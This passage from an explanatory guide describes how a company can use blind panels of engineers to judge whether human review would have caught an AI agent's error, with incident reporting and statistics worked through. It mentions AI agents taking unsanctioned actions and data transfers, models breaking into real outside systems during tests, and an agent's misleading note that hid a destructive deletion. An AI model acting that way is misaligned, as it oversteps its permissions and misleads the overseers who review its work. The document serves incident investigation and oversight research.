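The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide AI systems with systemic risk, broadly the most capable general-purpose ones, to report serious incidents. A code of practice details what this involves. Its third draft, from 2025, which Ezell and colleagues quote, commits companies to report the chain of events that led to the incident, as far as they can reconstruct it, and to supply a root cause analysis that describes the system's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. This is draft wording, so a company preparing a report should work from the text now in force.

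A report of this kind might still be of little help to an investigator. The chain of events includes an approval that a person gave, but not the prompt that the engineer would have received and never did. A company could therefore comply fully with the draft and still leave no evidence about whether human review would have worked better. Ezell and colleagues also complained in 2025 that the EU hadn't yet explained how to carry out a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. A duty to report serious incidents would probably not cover two weeks of one engineer's work.

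For incidents that these duties don't cover, the main public sources are voluntary databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both take their cases from news articles. Researchers can use them to count incidents by sector or type of harm, but they generally don't contain logs, system settings or information about tools. For example, an entry for the Chinese ship could include only what CNN's sources chose to tell CNN.

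### Which errors become incidents

Errors that people catch seldom become incidents, so a collection of incident reports makes human reviewers look worse than they are. If the engineer had refused the deletion, she would have kept her files and nobody would have recorded the error.

The distortion can be very large. Suppose engineers check everything an AI reviewer approves, and it passes them 200 errors. They catch 134 and miss 66, a conditional catch rate of 67%. If 1% of the catches and 20% of the misses become public, the public record will hold one or two catches and about 13 misses. Anyone who calculated a catch rate from those cases would get about 9%. In general,

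odds of a catch in the public record = true odds × (share of catches published / share of misses published)

Both shares in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Without the real shares, no count of published incidents, however large, can give a conditional catch rate.

When an AI reviewer works alone, selection can instead mislead readers into thinking a human would have done better. Every published failure then involves a mistake by the AI and none by a person, and readers have no matching list of the errors that people approved before the AI arrived.

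People stopped the error in two of the five incidents here, but these are cases with unusually informative accounts, not a sample, so they don't show how often people catch AI errors. METR alone has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Both catches also came to light for unusual reasons. The ship made the news because aircraft were already in the air. If the analyst had reread the manifest and discarded the chatbot's answer, CNN would have had nothing to report. Published catches therefore tend to be late and dramatic, and an investigator who relied on them would conclude that people notice errors only at the last moment.

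The maintainer's refusal became public because AISI reviewed the full set of runs after an alert about unusual data transfers. Its staff used automated scanning and expert analysis, and counted every unsanctioned action they found, whether or not it caused harm. On its own, the refusal might have looked like an ordinary rejected contribution to a software project.

A company can copy this approach on a small scale by drawing a random sample of sessions each month, searching them for harmful requests, and recording what the AI reviewer or the person did with each one. Because the sessions are chosen whether or not anything went wrong, harmful requests that were stopped would be as likely to appear as those that caused losses. The searchers would still miss errors they don't recognise, and harmful requests may be so rare that a year of sampling finds only a few. Planting errors avoids both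 problems, but the company has to guess which errors to plant. A sample of real sessions is a good source of examples.

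## Assessing a single incident step by step

A company can find out with fairly little effort whether its own people would have stopped a particular request. It can hide the request among harmless ones, show them to a dozen engineers who haven't heard about the incident, and adjust the result for the differences between a test and real work. This section uses the deleted home folder as its example, with invented figures for the company.

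*An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care* (Graber, Hartz et al., 2005) tried something similar in a malpractice case. The researchers wrote up the hospital record of a woman with severe abdominal pain, stopping a few hours before she died. They sent it to 20 Iowa physicians, drawn at random from 234 peers of the defendant, and 18 replied for $50 each. All 18 would have ordered a CT scan or called in a surgeon at admission, and 16 rated the care as substandard. It was wise to ask for both answers, because the first is about what doctors would have done and the second is about what they should have done. But there were no decoys, and the physicians knew that the survey was about malpractice, so they had good reason to look for a mistake.

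### Setting the rules before looking

The company first chooses an average engineer on its own staff, doing ordinary work, as the reference reviewer, because it wants to decide whether to give approvals like this one back to people. It also writes down that a catch means refusing approval because `$HOME` might be the real folder.

Next, it sets thresholds for three labels: prediction error, shared failure and undecided. These should depend on what it would cost to make the wrong repair. Let p be the chance that the reference reviewer would have caught the deletion, and let

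- P be the cost of wrongly calling it a prediction error, for example by handing deletions back to engineers who then approve them anyway
- S be the cost of wrongly calling it a shared failure, for example by improving the prompt but keeping an AI reviewer that misses things the engineers would catch
- U be the cost of leaving it undecided, including temporary safeguards and further investigation.

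The expected losses for the labels "prediction error", "shared failure" and "undecided" are (1 − p)P, pS and U, respectively. "Prediction error" therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is above 1 − U/P, and "shared failure" has the lowest when p is below U/S. Between the two thresholds, "undecided" has the lowest. If U is so high that there is no gap between the thresholds, the company should choose "prediction error" when p is above P/(P + S) and "shared failure" when p is below it.

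| Situation | P | S | U | Shared failure below | Prediction error above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same | $20,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 | 30% | 70% |
| Deleted home folder | $40,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 | 40% | 80% |
| Deleted production database | $40,000 | $80,000 | $8,000 | 10% | 80% |

For the database, keeping a reviewer with a flaw that people don't have could be disastrous, so the company should call the failure shared only if people would almost certainly have missed it too. If nobody can estimate the consequences, 30% and 70% are reasonable default thresholds.

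The company should settle all this before it sees any results. Someone who already knows the estimate is 28% can easily choose costs that give the label they want.

### Freezing what the reviewer would have seen

The investigator now reconstructs the prompt the engineer would have received. The prompt shows the command with `$HOME` unexpanded and the agent's note about a temporary folder, and the engineer can scroll up to see earlier commands. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an interface can hide the evidence a reviewer needs, so the panel should see the same screen.

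Forensic laboratories have a worksheet for deciding what an examiner should see. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, describes how analysts rate each piece of information from 1 to 5 for biasing power, objectivity and relevance to the task. The incident ticket's title, "Home folder wiped", is highly biasing and irrelevant, so it stays out of the packet. The AI reviewer's approval also stays out, because an engineer reviewing in its place would never have seen it.

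The agent's note is also biasing, and it is wrong. A forensic laboratory would want to keep such a note from its examiner, but the investigator should leave it in because the aim is to find out what an engineer would have decided with the note in front of her, not to get the most accurate verdict on the command.

If the records don't show whether the prompt would have displayed `$HOME` or the full path, the company can run one panel with each version and report both results.

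### Running the blind panel

The investigator knows how the incident turned out, so someone else should run the panel. *Biased and Biasing*, a paper on bias in the justice system, recommends this kind of separation. For example, the person who collected fingerprints at a crime scene shouldn't also compare them in the laboratory.

In some American lawsuits over missed findings on scans, an intermediary already hides the disputed scan among a few similar ones (Robinson and Mehta, 2021, *Bias in Radiology Litigation*). In one version, the expert interprets every scan afresh. In another, the expert also sees the original reports and judges whether each met the standard of care. The first version is the right model for this panel because it tests what someone would have noticed. Lawyers have used the two versions in more than 130 cases, according to Robinson and Mehta, who run the company that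 sells them. That shows the method is practical, but not that its verdicts are accurate. The experts also know that at least one scan is the subject of a lawsuit, which probably makes them more suspicious than they would be at work.

In the example, a colleague from another team picks 14 engineers at random and tells them only that the company is studying how people use approval prompts. Each engineer answers 21 prompts, which takes about half an hour. One is the deletion, somewhere in the second half, and the other 20 are decoys. Five of the decoys are harmless deletions, since engineers who see only one deletion may refuse it just because it stands out.

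The engineers approve or refuse each prompt with a click, as they would at work. The colleague waits until they have finished the set before asking for reasons, because explaining every decision on the spot would make them more careful than usual. The engineers then go back over their refusals and a few of their approvals, giving a reason and a confidence level for each. The colleague asks the engineers only about their own decisions, since people are poor judges of what their peers do. Graber and colleagues cite a study in which 64% of physicians with unorthodox views thought those views were mainstream.

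Finally, the company asks the engineers whether they recognised any of the cases. It leaves this question until the end because asking it earlier would tip them off. Two engineers had heard about the lost folder, so the company leaves them out, following a rule it had set beforehand.

### From five refusals to an estimate

Of the remaining 12 engineers, 5 refuse the deletion, or 42%. They also refuse 24 of their 240 decoys, or 10%.

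Twelve people are a small sample, so the true rate could be well above or below 42%. One way to calculate a range is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every catch rate as equally likely before the panel meets. After 5 refusals and 7 approvals, the updated distribution is Beta(6, 8), with 95% of the probability between 19% and 68%.

Some of the five may have refused without recognising the error. Suppose a share c of engineers recognise it and refuse, and the rest refuse at the same rate f as they refuse decoys. The share who refuse is then c + (1 − c)f, which gives

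c = (share who refuse − f) / (1 − f) = (0.417 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 35%

This assumes that an engineer who misses the error finds the deletion no more alarming than a typical decoy, which is doubtful for `rm -rf`. The engineers refused 12 of the 60 harmless deletions (20%), and using that rate lowers the estimate to 27%.

The engineers' reasons are a more direct check. Four of the five wrote that `$HOME` might be the real folder, and the fifth wanted to keep the temporary files for debugging. Only the first four count as catches, so the catch rate is 4 out of 12, or 33%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 61%. This roughly agrees with the formula. If the two disagreed, I would trust the reasons, provided the engineers gave them before they learned the outcome.

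The reference reviewer is an engineer at work, though, so the last two rows below apply the two adjustments based on the Boston mammogram experiment:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the panel that refused | 42% | 19% to 68% |
| After removing guesses | 35% | 10% to 65% |
| At work, if the same proportion is lost | 28% | 8% to 52% |
| At work, if the odds fall equally | 15% | 4% to 37% |

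The intervals reflect only chance variation in which 12 engineers took part. They are calculated as if the 10% false-alarm rate and the Boston adjustments were exact, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Revealing the outcome

The colleague now tells the panel that the command deleted a real home folder, and asks again what they would have done. Eleven of the 12 say they would have refused it. The company should still use the original count of five refusals.

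This step follows a method from forensic science. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposes that examiners first analyse the mark from the crime scene, record how confident they are, and only then look at the suspect's sample. They may revise their analysis afterwards, but only within limits, and changing a confident judgement calls for extra scrutiny or might not be allowed at all. For an incident, the panel can rule out revisions entirely, because nothing it learns later could have helped the engineer that afternoon.

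The recorded confidence is still useful. Suppose two of the four engineers who caught the error were barely more than 50% sure. They might well have clicked approve on a busier day, which makes the lower of the two estimates for work a little more plausible.

The jump from 5 to 11 isn't a clean measure of hindsight bias, because giving an earlier verdict may also have contributed to it. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes experiments in which people who made an intermediate judgement later gave more extreme judgements than people who hadn't, even though both groups had the same information. To measure the bias properly, the company would need a second group that learned the outcome before giving any verdict.

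The second round is more useful for finding a fix. If most of the engineers who approved the deletion say that the full path would have alerted them, the company has an idea worth testing. They may be wrong, so the company should show the improved prompt to engineers who haven't seen the case.

### Comparing the result and choosing a label

A panel's result is easier to trust if it fits what the company already knows about similar errors. Suppose the company has also planted variations of this error in live work, and its engineers caught 20% of those its AI reviewer had missed. That falls within the panel's range of 15% to 28%. Anthropic's testers did worse late in their sessions, but this command, unlike theirs, looked like part of a job the engineer had requested.

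If the panel had produced an estimate of 80%, the investigator would need to look for an explanation before believing it. This deletion might have been unusually easy to spot, or the panel might have seen more than the engineer would have. Word of the incident might also have spread further than anyone admitted.

A senior engineer's estimate of how often colleagues catch such errors can't replace a measured rate. *Statistics, Not Experts* (Meadow and Sunstein, 2001) describes a survey in which specialists estimated how long a child with suspected meningitis waits for antibiotics in their own hospitals. The median estimate was 46 minutes among emergency specialists and 80 minutes among infectious disease specialists, but records of 93 children at two Chicago hospitals showed a median of 120 minutes. The specialists worked at various hospitals, so the comparison isn't exact, but 200 cases from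 two other states had similar delays. The specialists apparently described something closer to good practice than to usual practice, and senior engineers may do the same.

Both estimates for work are below the 40% threshold, so the company labels the deletion a shared failure. Because the upper end of the range is 52%, the company also considers whether more reviewers could change the label. Even if 12 more engineers took part and 8 caught the deletion, with the same false-alarm rate, the higher estimate would rise only to 39%, so a bigger panel is unlikely to be worth the trouble.

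With the same evidence, the loss of a production database would be undecided, because both estimates are above that threshold of 10%.

The report should give the range next to the label, as in "Shared failure; an engineer at work had roughly a 15% to 28% chance of catching it, and anything from 4% to 52% is plausible." This is much more informative than the label alone, and it shows that a person might have saved the folder.

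### How many reviewers a panel needs

A small panel can distinguish an error that most reviewers catch from one that most reviewers miss. Suppose the company knows that either 20% or 80% of reviewers would catch the error, and it chooses 80% if most of the panel catches it and 20% otherwise. It will choose the wrong rate 3.3% of the time with seven reviewers and 5.8% of the time with five.

Rates that are closer together need far more people. These are the smallest odd-numbered panels for which the majority is wrong no more than about 5% of the time:

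| Rates to tell apart | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 7 |
| 30% and 70% | 15 |
| 40% and 60% | 67 |

The number of reviewers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. Distinguishing 40% from 60% takes about nine times as many reviewers as distinguishing 20% from 80% with the same confidence, because the gap is a third as wide.

Graber and colleagues planned their survey with a similar calculation. They expected about 16 replies, which gives a standard error of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16), or 12.5 percentage points. The result should be within 25 points of the true figure about 95% of the time. They would have needed 64 replies to halve that margin.

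Finding 67 engineers to settle a close case is seldom worth the effort. When the two mistakes would do about equal harm and the catch rate is near 50%, the worse repair can be expected to do only slightly more harm than the better one. The company would usually do better to spend the time on a repair that works whether or not a reviewer would have caught the failure, such as hourly backups.

### Reviewers who have heard about the incident

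Engineers at a small company soon hear about a lost folder. If the two who recognised the case had stayed on the panel and both refused, the share of refusals would have been 50% (7 of 14) instead of 42%. Running the panel within a few days and changing the names of the project and the folder make engineers less likely to recognise the case. If nearly everyone knows, the company can recruit engineers from another office or hire contractors, but they will be less familiar with the systems involved and may miss something local engineers would catch.

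Excluding everyone who has heard about the incident can also distort the result, because the engineers who know the affected system best may be the first to hear about it. If many of them are excluded, the panel's catch rate may be lower than that of the people who would have handled the request.

### Runs that are too long to reread

Half an hour is enough for 21 prompts, but some agents run for much longer. In late 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts needed about 31 minutes to analyse each run, and the runs averaged 33 steps. At that pace, each panel member would need almost 16 hours to analyse a run of 1,000 steps.

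The panel doesn't have to find the original mistake, which helps because people often disagree about where it is. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step where long agent runs had gone wrong. Two students reading the same run chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of comparisons. For the deletion, the log records exactly when the AI reviewer approved the request, so the panel can start there with whatever recent history the engineer would have had on her screen.

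If earlier events matter, an AI model can summarise them, but it should not point to the error. *SearchAuditor* (2026) gave its human readers runs in which a model that knew the correct answer had marked where things had probably gone wrong. That is sensible for labelling failures, which averaged 73 messages each, but a panel shown such marks would no longer be blind. *LongRCA Bench* used a model to give its readers factual summaries of what the agent did, without judging the cause, which is a better approach here.

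Even an accurate excerpt may make the danger easier to see. Anthropic showed copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual outputs from its incident without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original model had been to read those outputs as signs that the system was real. People may also judge a step more clearly when they haven't just spent hours on work that seemed to be going well. The company could test this by giving a few engineers the whole session and comparing their verdicts with the panel's.

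### When experts are scarce

A company may have only three people who understand the system. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields independently judged each of 40 data analyses. They agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual reviewers passed the analyses 69% of the time on average, but a majority of the three passed 78%. A company with three experts should therefore report how each one voted and accept that "undecided" will often be the right label.

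The company can also save experts' time by showing the case to one expert at a time. If the first seven all approve the deletion, a uniform prior gives a 95% interval of 0% to 37%. The whole interval is below the 40% threshold, even before any adjustment for work, so the company can stop. It has to set this rule in advance, or it will be tempted to stop whenever the result looks convenient.

AI readers can't replace the panel. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), four AI models read the same 20 failed runs without seeing an earlier diagnosis. Pairs of models named the same fault in 112 of 120 comparisons. That consistency could make them very useful for working out what went wrong. But the models knew that the runs had failed, and their agreement doesn't show whether a person would have noticed anything at the time.

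### Investigators with a stake in the answer

The team that built the AI reviewer would probably prefer the label "shared failure", which excuses its product, while a manager who opposed the purchase might prefer "prediction error". Most of the procedure limits their influence, because the thresholds, the definition of a catch and the rule for leaving people out are fixed before the panel meets.

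Either of them could still run several panels and report only the most convenient one. Blinding in court has the same weakness. Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* describes an arrangement in which an intermediary hides from the expert which side is paying. But the lawyer reads the expert's report before deciding whether to disclose it, so a jury may never hear about an unfavourable one. To prevent selective reporting, the company can file its plan with someone outside the investigation before the first panel starts, and commit to reporting every panel it runs.

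For a serious incident, the company should let outsiders run the investigation. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. METR can see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. To judge whether a person would have stopped an AI failure, outsiders need similar access, including to the original prompts and the panel's first verdicts. With only the company's summary, they can't check whether the panel saw `$HOME` or `/home/anna`.
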